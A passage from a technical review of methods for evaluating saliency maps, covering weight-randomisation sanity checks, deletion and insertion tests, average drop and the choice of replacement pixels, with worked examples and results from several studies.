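The background gets 0 whatever the weights are, so both maps show the digit. Without signs, the two products rank the pixels identically and their correlation is 1, compared with −0.33 when signs are kept. A developer who displays only absolute values would see nearly the same picture from both networks. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map and makes the maps similar regardless of the weights.

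Edges can appear even without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a one-layer network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions around it are active. In an even area, either all the positions are active or none are, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, only some are active, so the gradient changes. Edges therefore show up even when the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks.

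### When the task hides the difference

Two maps may also look alike because the picture contains only one thing to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image shows only a digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may too, so an accurate method could highlight it for both and wrongly fail the check. ImageNet photographs are less extreme, but many show a single object in the middle.

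Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network and a random one should respond to different things. They removed the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to distinguish whole digits from halved ones. Its guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network. They also added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both were right 99% of the time, and guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

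The last task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one photograph determined the label. After the network was fine-tuned to about 77% accuracy, its maps covered only the relevant photograph. Before fine-tuning, its maps had covered both, as did a random network's.

The evidence consists of example maps, with no measured similarities, but a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. These cases don't make its maps more useful on ordinary pictures, where a viewer still can't tell whether the network has learned anything. They suggest running the weight check on images that contain several things the network could use. The X-ray from the invented hospital, with both a printed letter and a tumour, would be a better test image than a single digit.

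Pixel gradients and guided backpropagation both pass the check on these tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld doubt that it is strict enough for choosing between methods.

### Noise and half-random networks

The weight check rewards noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, trace this to the formula for SSIM, which multiplies several factors. One of them is

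(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. For identical maps the factor is 1. For unrelated maps the covariance is 0, which leaves only *C* on top, so the factor is close to 0. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore seem extremely sensitive to the weights.

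When Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their four similarity measures, pairs of unrelated Gaussian noise maps scored within about 0.001 of 0 on each. Pixel gradients in deep networks statistically resemble noise, so part of the gradients' good score may come from noise rather than sensitivity to the model.

Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, whether their weights are trained or random. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. If one group of inputs to a neuron is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, their theorem implies that, with random weights, the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong one at most about 3% of the time.

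A ResNet preserves even more, because its skip connections carry a copy of a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network layer by layer, barely changed. This was the right result, because the network's output had barely changed either, and a method whose map changed completely would have been less accurate.

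This helps explain a conflict with deletion tests, which measure how far removing the highlighted regions lowers the score. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly in the weight check. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet images, these methods clearly beat pixel gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Most of these researchers had helped develop LRP, and they concede that deletion tests are imperfect because the edited images look unnatural. The argument about noise still holds. Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight check only to establish whether randomisation affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass.

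Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the check in two ways. Their smooth version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The largest gap between methods on VGG-16 fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM. The efficient version compares only the trained network with a completely random one, and it replaces similarity with entropy, a measure of how evenly a map's values spread over their range:

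score = (entropy with random network − entropy with trained network) / entropy with trained network.

A method that always returns noise should score about 0, because its maps are no more disordered for a random network than for a trained one.

The rankings changed considerably. Under the efficient version, guided backpropagation moved above pixel gradients, reversing the order in the original study. No method was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset, and in some of them a random map still ranked above Grad-CAM or a version of LRP. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the checks on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original check scored 0.52 to 0.69 and the efficient version 0.55 to 0.74, and the differences were not always statistically significant.

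The maps from all ten methods tested changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so every method passes if any change counts. That includes guided backpropagation, whose failure in 2018 therefore depended on how much change the researchers expected. If a map stays the same when every layer is random, on an image with several possible cues, that is good grounds for rejecting the method, but a change only justifies further testing.

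Developers still sometimes conclude more from this check than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomising the weights of a vision transformer called HiT, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but noise would give the same low similarity. Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves, also showed more similarity than rank correlation.

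### Requiring a map to beat the controls

A method that produces only noise can pass the weight check, but it can't beat a noise map in a deletion test. In the preprint *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) accepted a heatmap only if it passed this comparison. Their classifier decides whether a photograph in an online shop's customer review is real or AI-generated. They trained it with whole-image labels, using a collection of 169,751 real photographs and 16,776 generated ones. They kept a ready-made image encoder unchanged and trained only a small network, the head, on top of it.

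The researchers tested heatmaps on two detectors, which differ because of a shortcut in the data. The real photographs were WebP files and the generated images were JPEGs, so an early detector scored 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out images. Its score fell to 0.7254 when the researchers converted the generated images to WebP. They then retrained it with the generated images converted, but the real photographs still carried traces of earlier processing. This first-fix detector caught only 24.7% of generated images in their original format. For the final detector, they put real and generated images through the same last encoding step.

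The rule for accepting a map is strict about uncertainty. For each image, the researchers blur the regions that the map ranks highest, one after another, and record the average drop in the score. They do the same with the control map and subtract:

advantage = drop with the heatmap − drop with the control map.

The control maps are uniform noise, a centred blob and the edges of the image. The deletion test compares the heatmap with noise, the strongest control in that test. The localisation test compares it with the blob or the edges, whichever does better. A heatmap passes only if the whole 95% interval for its average advantage over the control lies above 0.

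To test maps of local changes, the researchers used AI tools to insert objects into real photographs or repaint parts of them. This gave 368 edited images but only 217 distinct scenes, because some images shared a background photograph. Three edits of the same photograph of a kitchen table are not independent evidence, since the detector may react to the table in the same way each time.

The researchers allow for this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They average the advantage within each scene, draw 217 scenes at random, allowing repeats, and take the mean of the draw. They do this 2,000 times and use the middle 95% of the means as the interval. Resampling scenes instead of individual images made the intervals 4.8% to 63.7% wider but didn't change the order of the methods.

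### The same maps on two detectors

No map measurably outperformed noise on the first-fix detector. That detector called 96 of 100 edited images real, so its logit was negative and nearly constant. If blurring any part of an image barely changes the score, a deletion test can hardly distinguish even a good map from noise.

On the selected detector, twelve of the seventeen maps beat noise on edited images, and eight did on fully generated images. The seventeen include two controls, the centred blob and the edge map, neither of which beat noise, so twelve of the fifteen real methods passed on edited images. The table gives results for some of them, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two columns measure localisation. Pixel precision is the average precision when every pixel counts as a separate guess about the edited region, and pointing is the hit rate in the pointing game.

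| Map | Advantage, generated images | Advantage, edited images | Pixel precision | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | – | – | 0.170 | 0.075 |
| Centred blob | −0.058 [−0.120, −0.002] | 0.037 [−0.055, 0.098] | 0.462 | 0.560 |
| Edges | −0.037 [−0.085, 0.005] | 0.015 [−0.009, 0.040] | 0.380 | 0.650 |
| Occlusion | 0.113 [0.062, 0.155] | 0.176 [0.139, 0.220] | 0.256 | 0.605 |
| Attention rollout | 0.078 [0.056, 0.100] | 0.159 [0.126, 0.197] | 0.360 | 0.420 |
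| Integrated Gradients | 0.069 [0.048, 0.092] | 0.119 [0.088, 0.158] | 0.180 | 0.170 |
| Grad-CAM for transformers | −0.042 [−0.077, −0.011] | 0.006 [−0.034, 0.053] | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| Region ensemble | 0.059 [0.026, 0.089] | 0.155 [0.124, 0.193] | 0.466 | 0.440 |
| Pooling decomposition | 0.052 [0.024, 0.085] | 0.045 [0.019, 0.073] | 0.138 | 0.240 |

Kuturin and colleagues designed the last two methods. The region ensemble combines three maps, including one made by blurring small connected groups of similar pixels. Pooling decomposition splits up the step in which the encoder merges its patches. None of the three Grad-CAM variants they tested, including the one in the table, showed an advantage over noise on either kind of image.

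This run used only 200 of the 368 edited images, and it resampled edited images instead of scenes, so its intervals are probably too narrow. The twelve passes still look fairly safe, because all twelve intervals would stay above 0 even if each were 63.7% wider, though the one for pooling decomposition would be only just above. By chance alone, fewer than one of seventeen such intervals should lie entirely above 0. The results on generated images are less certain because they are based on 60 images.

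### Edits that spill outside their masks

The maps ranked very differently on localisation. The edge map had the best pointing score of any map available for all 200 images, and the centred blob was level with the region ensemble on pixel precision. Pooling decomposition passed both deletion tests but overlapped with the edits less than noise did. Occlusion had one of the largest advantages in the deletion test but scored far below the centred blob on pixel precision.

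The size of the edit affects the comparison. On the 58 images with small edits, the region ensemble scored 0.336 on pixel precision and the blob 0.290. On the eight with the largest edits, the blob scored higher, at 0.925 to 0.743, because a very large edit almost always covers the centre. The detector recognised only 75 of the 200 edited images as AI-made. When the researchers gave every missed image a score of 0, the region ensemble's score fell from 0.466 to 0.200 and the blob's to 0.175.

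The masks also do not reliably show where the evidence is. Each mask marks the region that the researchers told the editing tool to change, but the tools changed other parts of the picture too. In the 183 images with inserted objects, which came from an OpenAI image generator, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask. For the two tools that repainted parts of photographs, the medians were 1.14% and 0.19%. In 37 of the 368 images, more of the change lay outside the mask than inside. A map that highlights pixels outside the mask may therefore be showing real traces of the edit, but doing so would lower its localisation score.

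RISE had the largest advantage on edited images, 0.177, but its localisation scores are based on only five of its 200 maps because the others contained no positive values. Kuturin and colleagues attribute this partly to the detector classifying most of the images as real. RISE averages logits here, and a logit is negative whenever the detector favours "real". A map can therefore be negative everywhere and still rank the regions usefully, which is all the deletion test requires.

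### Why passing is not enough

Attention rollout had the third-largest advantage over noise on both edited and generated images, although it depends only on the encoder, which training left unchanged. Randomising the trained head's weights would not change the rollout map, so the map would fail the first step of the weight check. Rollout presumably beat noise because the encoder attends to regions that happen to matter to the head.

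A map also only has to rank the regions better than chance to beat noise. In the invented hospital, a map that highlighted the printed letter and the tumour equally would pass easily, because blurring the letter lowers the score so much. The map would still misrepresent the classifier, which ignores the tumour.

The result may also depend on the replacement. Kuturin and colleagues used only blur on the selected detector, but on the first-fix detector, switching from blur to average colour reversed the sign of the advantage for their region-based maps. They describe their rule as necessary but not sufficient and do not claim to have found a faithful map.

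Failing is also weak evidence. One of their region methods, which blurs one group of similar pixels at a time, passed on edited images with an advantage of 0.135 but failed on the 60 generated images, where its advantage was 0.037, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.076. That interval includes 0 but also advantages larger than some of those that passed, so more images might have changed the verdict. Every method failed on the first-fix detector, including all twelve that later passed, because of the detector and not the maps.

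A method can also fail because of the software. One established method for transformers returned a blank map for every image because the detector's attention code gave it no gradients. Kuturin and colleagues recorded it as invalid and left it out of the comparison, since these blank maps are not evidence about the method itself.

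## Removing and restoring the highlighted regions

A deletion test removes regions of the image one at a time, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records how fast the target score falls. An insertion test starts from an emptied image, restores the regions in the same order and records how fast the score rises. If the highest-ranked regions drive the output, the score should change early in both tests. Researchers use these tests widely, partly because neither needs human annotation.

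### The two curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, set out both tests in the paper that introduced the RISE heatmap method. They wanted an alternative to localisation scores, which mark down a faithful map if the classifier relies on the background. Their deletion test has five steps:

1. Record the classifier's probability for the class on the full image.
2. Sort the pixels from the highest map value to the lowest.
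3. Blacken the next *N* pixels and record the probability again.
4. Repeat step 3 until the whole image is black.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores *N* original pixels at a time until the image is complete. Because the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the area under each curve is close to the average of the recorded scores. With *n* steps,

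deletion = 1/(*n* + 1) × Σₖ *S*(image without its top *k* groups of pixels)

insertion = 1/(*n* + 1) × Σₖ *S*(emptied image with its top *k* groups restored),

where *k* runs from 0 to *n*. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

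An earlier version of the deletion test measures the area above the curve. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, starting with the highest-ranked square. Their measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average fall in the score after *L* steps:

AOPC = 1/(*L* + 1) × Σₖ [ *S*(full image) − *S*(image after *k* steps) ],

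with *k* from 0 to *L*, averaged over all the test images. If both tests use the same steps and the same replacement, AOPC equals the full image's score minus the deletion score, so a high AOPC is good.

### Two rankings of four patches

The two tests can disagree even when the classifier behaves sensibly. Suppose an image has four patches, A, B, C and D. The classifier gives 0.5 if A, B or both are present and adds 0.4 if C is present, while D has no effect. The full image scores 0.9 and an empty one scores 0.

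One heatmap ranks the patches C, A, B, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D. The table shows the score after each step.

| Test and order | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: C, A, B, D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Deletion: A, C, B, D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Insertion: C, A, B, D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
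| Insertion: A, C, B, D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 |

The first map does better on deletion and the second does better on insertion. Removing A first doesn't change the model's score, because B is still there, while removing C immediately lowers it by 0.4. On an empty image, adding A alone raises the score by 0.5, while adding C alone raises it by only 0.4. Deletion therefore rewards maps that rank necessary regions first, and insertion rewards maps that rank sufficient regions first. When evidence is redundant, there may be no single ranking that is best on both tests.

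Out-of-distribution images can't be the cause of this conflict, because the rule defines a sensible score for every combination of patches. People often blame them for conflicts like this, since a half-blackened photograph looks unlike the classifier's training images.

The concern affects which test researchers prefer. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because the first images in that test stay close to the original, whereas insertion begins with an image far from anything real. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) makes the same argument and adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores. But insertion is better at detecting sufficient evidence. In the example, a developer who used only deletion would not learn that A alone supports a higher score than C.

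If both tests use the same replacement for removed regions, restoring regions in the order C, A, B, D produces the same images as removing them in the order D, B, A, C, but in reverse. Petsiuk and colleagues use black for one test and blur for the other, so their two scores don't have this exact relationship.

### What the ranking leaves out

Both curves depend only on the order of the regions. Suppose one map gives C, A, B and D the values 0.40, 0.26, 0.24 and 0, and another gives them 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Their deletion and insertion scores are identical, although a viewer would conclude from the second map that A and B barely matter. For the test, Samek and colleagues define a heatmap as an ordered list of locations. The preprint *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also describes AOPC as a test of a ranking.

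Other tests use the map's values. *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) describes a deletion test that computes the correlation between each region's map value and how much the score changes when that region is removed. Doubling every value in the map would not change this correlation.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also checks the size of the values. It treats the map as a forecast of how much the score will fall after a change to the image:

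infidelity = average over *I* of [ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ φᵢ − ( *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* − *I*) ) ]².

Here φᵢ is the map's value for input *i*, and *I* is a random change that the test subtracts from the image *x*. The sum is the drop the map predicts, and the difference in round brackets is the actual drop. A lower score is better.

In the four-patch example, each patch counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and each is removed with probability one half. A map that assigns 0.4 to C, 0.25 each to A and B, and 0 to D has an infidelity of 0.03. Its errors all come from cases where only one of A and B is missing, because the map predicts a fall of 0.25 from that removal, which actually has no effect. Doubling all the map's values raises the infidelity to 0.42 without changing either curve.

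No map can reach an infidelity of 0 for this classifier. Such a map would have to give A and B values of 0 each, because neither matters alone, but those values would also have to add up to 0.5, because the two matter together. Some of the error therefore comes from the heatmap format rather than the method that made the map.

### Average drop and the all-ones map

Another common test keeps the highlighted regions and removes the rest in one step. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, multiply the image by the heatmap, so that pixels with a map value of 1 stay as they are and pixels with a value of 0 turn black. If *Y* is the classifier's confidence on the full image and *O* is its confidence on the masked one, then

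average drop = average over images of max(0, *Y* − *O*) / *Y* × 100%.

A fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50%. The drop is divided by the confidence on the full image, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 also counts as 50%, and images the classifier was barely confident about weigh as much as the rest. If the confidence rises, the drop counts as 0. A companion measure tracks how often that happens.

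The average drop does not penalise a map for highlighting too much. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so *O* equals *Y* and the drop is 0, the best possible result. In the four-patch example, a map that highlights only A and C gets a drop of 0, and so does a map that also highlights the irrelevant D.

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) tested this loophole on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Its "Fake-CAM" is 1 everywhere except for a single 0 in the top-left corner. Software often rescales a map by subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range, which would mean dividing by zero if every value were the same. The table shows the results for the VGG-16 network. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently, and Score-CAM uses changes in the score instead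 of gradients.

| Map | Average drop (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15% | 32.9% | 35.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42% | 11.1% | 19.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88% | 8.8% | 36.6% |
| Score-CAM | 26.13% | 9.5% | 47.0% |

Fake-CAM easily wins on average drop but does poorly on deletion. Insertion is a less reliable check. Fake-CAM had a higher insertion score than Grad-CAM on one of the six networks that Poppi and colleagues tried, and a lower score on the other five. Almost all of Fake-CAM's pixels have the same value, so the order in which the test restores them depends on how the software breaks ties and not on the classifier.

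A variant of average drop masks the highlighted regions instead, so a larger fall in the class score is better. An all-ones map would still do well, because it would black out the entire image. Poppi and colleagues propose combining average drop with a penalty for large highlighted areas and a measure of whether the map stays the same when the method explains the masked image. Fake-CAM scores close to zero on this combined metric. But the penalty is based on the assumption that the evidence is compact, so it would also lower the score of a faithful map for a classifier that uses the whole image.

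The numbers also vary between studies. Chattopadhay and colleagues reported average drops of 46.56% for Grad-CAM and 36.84% for Grad-CAM++, using VGG-16 on ImageNet. Poppi and colleagues also found a larger drop for Grad-CAM, but the gap between the two methods was more than three times as wide.

### Step size, patch size and stopping point

Removing one pixel at a time would take 50,176 runs of the classifier for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so researchers remove pixels in groups. Large groups hide differences between maps. If the four-patch test removes two patches at a time, the orders C, A, B, D and A, C, B, D become the same test, because both remove A and C first. Both then score 0.47 on deletion and 0.60 on insertion, so the test can no longer detect the disagreement.

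The map's resolution also affects the scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* varied the grid size of its own heatmap method on 1,000 ImageNet images. Sharper maps did better on deletion, and coarser, more spread-out maps did better on insertion. According to the paper, a spread-out map restores more of the secondary evidence, which helps when the test starts from a black image. A developer could therefore improve either score by changing the grid, without learning anything more about the classifier.

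Some researchers stop before removing the whole image. Samek and colleagues removed only the first 100 squares, which cover 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the order of the most relevant regions. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that other studies stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels.

Stopping the test early can reverse its result. In the four-patch example, the order A, B, C, D has a deletion score of 0.44 over the full curve, which is better than the 0.48 for C, D, A, B. But after two removals, the average fall is 0.17 for A, B, C, D and 0.27 for C, D, A, B. Stopping there would give the better score to C, D, A, B, even though it ranks the irrelevant patch, D, second.

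### Logits, probabilities and confident classifiers

The choice between logit and probability can also reverse a result. Suppose an image has a logit of 6 and the test removes regions in three steps. With one map the logit falls from 6 to 2, 1 and −4, and with another it falls to 5, −1 and −4. Averaged over all four values, where lower is better, the first map scores better in logits (1.25 against 1.5) but worse in probabilities (0.66 against 0.57), because its large early fall from 6 to 2 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.88.

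The test can use either the logit or the probability, but it should use the score that the map is meant to explain. If a map explains the duck logit but the test measures the duck probability, the map could be marked down because removing some water changed the goose logit, which in turn changed the duck probability.

A classifier's overall confidence also affects the result. If the full image scores only 0.3, the deletion score will probably be low however poor the map is. Gomez and Mouchère therefore divide every score on the curve by the highest one. This makes images with different starting scores more comparable, but it also gives a barely confident prediction the same weight as a fully confident one.

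### Comparing with a random order

A deletion score of 0.38 is hard to interpret without a random order's score for comparison. For the four-patch classifier, the average over all 24 possible orders is 0.53 for both deletion and insertion. The two averages match because, when the order is random, both tests run the classifier on equally random sets of patches. Both maps in the example do clearly better than chance on both tests, which matters more than the small differences between the maps' scores.

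Published methods don't always beat a random baseline. In *Look at the Variance!*, a random baseline had a higher insertion score than occlusion maps in three of four comparisons on 2,000 ImageNet images. Samek and colleagues found that pixel gradients did worse than a random order on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. With the same classifier, pixel gradients beat the random order on photographs from MIT Places, the collection it was trained on, at least in the early steps. They suggest that the gradients were unreliable on SUN397 because its photographs differed from the classifier's training data.

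Samek and colleagues also found that all the methods beat random order by less on scenes than on ImageNet's photographs of objects. A cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so the order of removal matters less. A small advantage over random order may therefore be due to the images rather than the quality of the map.

Many applied papers now include these tests. For example, the preprint *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) applies deletion, insertion and weight-randomisation checks to Grad-CAM and concludes that the predictions follow the signing hand. A deletion test can support part of that conclusion if the map does better than chance, but it can't show that the classifier uses nothing else.

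### How certain the averages are

Scores vary widely from image to image. Gomez and Mouchère tested several methods on 100 random images and did not mark a winner on most of the tests because the standard deviations were large. But a standard deviation measures the spread between images, and the average can be much more certain. If the standard deviation is 0.27, the 95% interval for the average is about ±0.05 with 100 images and ±0.02 with 594. When two methods are compared on the same images, the most useful interval is for the average per-image difference, because taking differences removes the variation that both methods share.

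An interval reflects only the variation from whatever the researchers resampled. Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.1076 ± 0.0005 for RISE on ResNet-50, but that range comes from three runs with different random masks. It doesn't show how much the score would change with other photographs, or with another network trained the same way.

### Testing whether the map fits the network

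Some heatmap methods read quantities that a network uses to pass information forward, such as the attention weights of a vision transformer. Others reconstruct importance afterwards from gradients. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, preprint, May 2026) tests whether a closer fit between method and network leads to a better deletion score.

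They used WM-811K, a collection of semiconductor wafer maps that show which chips on a wafer passed or failed inspection. About 173,000 of the maps have a whole-image label, which is either one of eight defect patterns or "none". The researchers trained four networks from scratch on 64 × 64 pixel images. They used Grad-CAM for ResNet18, DenseNet121 and Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid like a convolutional network's. For ViT-Tiny, a standard vision transformer, they used attention rollout.

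The deletion test blackened pixels in 20 steps and recorded the probability of the predicted class. The table gives the results for one trained copy of each network on 198 wafers.

| Network and map | Deletion | Deletion, random order | Insertion | Deletion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.531 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.501 | 0.130 |
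| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.448 | 0.096 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.689 | 0.093 |

Rollout did far better than a random order, while Grad-CAM was close to chance on all three of its networks. This held across three trained copies of each network. Over 594 tests per network, rollout averaged 0.211 (95% interval 0.192 to 0.231), and the best Grad-CAM average was 0.432 (0.413 to 0.450). Jia and colleagues note that these intervals account for the choice of wafers but not for the full variation between trained networks.

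ViT-Tiny was also the least accurate of the four networks, but two checks suggest that this does not explain its low deletion score. Rollout kept its lead on the 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly, and Grad-CAM on the same ViT-Tiny scored 0.492, about the same as chance. The Grad-CAM result also makes it unlikely that rollout did better only because its grid is finer. Using only the last layer's attention weights gave a score of 0.367, between those of rollout and Grad-CAM.

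The "none" class shows a limit of the deletion test. Wafers in this class have no defect pattern to remove, and blackening pixels may not create one. The average deletion scores for this class ranged from 0.593 to 0.873. Excluding the class improved rollout's average deletion score from 0.211 to 0.163.

The RISE results weaken the case for matching the method to the network. RISE doesn't use a network's internal structure, yet it scored better than rollout and Grad-CAM on every network. Part of its advantage may come from the test, because RISE and the deletion test both blacken parts of the image. When regions were blurred instead of blackened, Grad-CAM on ResNet18, rather than rollout, had the best score of the four original pairings.

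The original ranking also did not hold on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects and materials. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks to separate good items from defective ones, then tested one copy of each network on 200 defective items.

| Network and map | Deletion | Deletion, RISE | Insertion | Insertion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 |
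| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.792 |

Rollout now had the worst deletion score of the four original pairings, and RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that used it. The researchers suggest that the earlier training on ImageNet changed how well each method matched its network, but they acknowledge that they can't separate this from differences in accuracy or in the task with their data. These classifiers may also classify a blackened patch as a defect, which would keep the "defective" score high as the real defect disappears.

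The two tests also ranked different maps first on three of the four networks. For ResNet18 and Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM did best on deletion and RISE did best on insertion. For ViT-Tiny, RISE did best on deletion and rollout did best on insertion. Only for DenseNet121 did the same map come first on both tests, and its insertion scores differed by just 0.007. Redundant evidence could produce this pattern, as it does with the four patches, but so could erratic responses to blackened photographs. These scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

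## Choosing what replaces the removed pixels

Removing a region requires replacing it with something else, and the choice of replacement changed some of the results in the studies by Kuturin and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues. One reason is that classifiers can respond erratically to unnatural images. The replacement also determines what the test compares the picture with, so the choice matters even for a model that never behaves erratically.

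### A reversal in a linear model

Suppose a model's score is *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ and the input is *x*₁ = 6 and *x*₂ = 1, which gives a score of 9. Replacing feature *i* with the value *r*ᵢ lowers the score by

*w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ),

where *w*ᵢ is the feature's weight. If the replacement is 0, the score falls by 6 for the first feature and by 3 for the second. If the replacement is each feature's average in the training data, and those averages are 5 and 0, the score falls by 1 and 3. The ranking has reversed, although the model and the input are the same.

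Both rankings are correct. The first feature adds 6 points compared with a blank input, but only 1 point compared with a typical input. The first ranking explains why the score is 9 instead of 0, and the second explains why it is higher than usual.

The replacement therefore determines which heatmap scores better. Gradient times input assigns the two features values of 6 and 3, while the plain gradient assigns them 1 and 3. When removed features are replaced with zeros, gradient times input has the better deletion score (4 against 5, where lower is better). When they are replaced with averages, the plain gradient has the better score (6.7 against 7.3).

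The preprint *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all get the best possible deletion score on a linear model when removed features are set to zero. It also claims that the plain gradient is best when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature. This second claim has the wrong sign, because the noise averages 0.5 and adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the model's score, as this table for the example shows.

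| Replacement | Fall for feature 1 | Fall for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | 3 |
| Training average (5 and 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Noise added to the feature | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Noise instead of the feature | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The plain gradient changes feature 2 first, which raises the average score from 9 to 10.5. Changing feature 1 first raises it only to 9.5, so the plain gradient gives the worst order. The same reversal affects the paper's claim about insertion. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's measurements, which replace pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. The broader conclusion, that the best map depends on the replacement even for a linear model, also holds, because zeros and averages are enough to show it.

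### Eleven replacements on one network

Picard and colleagues then tested a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using 14,000 explanations and 11 replacements. Some replacements were single colours, such as black or the dataset's average colour, and others were noise, shuffled pixels or images with scrambled frequencies. The deletion test ranked the heatmap methods very differently depending on the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favours a particular method. The insertion test's rankings were much more stable.

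The researchers also measured how unusual the edited images were for the network, using the distance between the network's internal representation of each edited image and that of the nearest normal image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out of distribution by this measure, whereas most of the deletion score came from images that were not. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion, which starts from replacement pixels alone, gives high scores to maps that quickly restore enough of the picture for the network to behave normally again, whatever the replacement. Insertion's stable ranking, which seems to count in its favour, could therefore mean only that the same maps do this well with each replacement.

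The researchers repeated the tests on a vision transformer with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations. Deletion was just as unstable, and insertion depended more on the replacement than it had for the ResNet50.

They wanted a replacement that removes the evidence and keeps the image within the network's training distribution, but none of the usual replacements did both. Those that lowered the logits most also pushed the images out of distribution fastest, while gentler replacements left more evidence behind. In a separate experiment, *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each segment of an image with its own average colour hid less information from a classifier than filling all the segments with one fixed colour. The difference grew as the segments got smaller, because a small segment is already nearly one colour.

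Replacement pixels can themselves lead a network to predict a class. Picard and colleagues found that a ResNet50 confidently assigned classes to most images made only of replacement pixels. They therefore proposed making a replacement for each network by optimising an image until the activations just before the final layer are as close to 0 as possible. This gave a better compromise between removing evidence and staying in distribution. However, the optimisation may not find the best image, and the paper doesn't show that the resulting rankings of heatmaps are more accurate.

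### Retraining after removal

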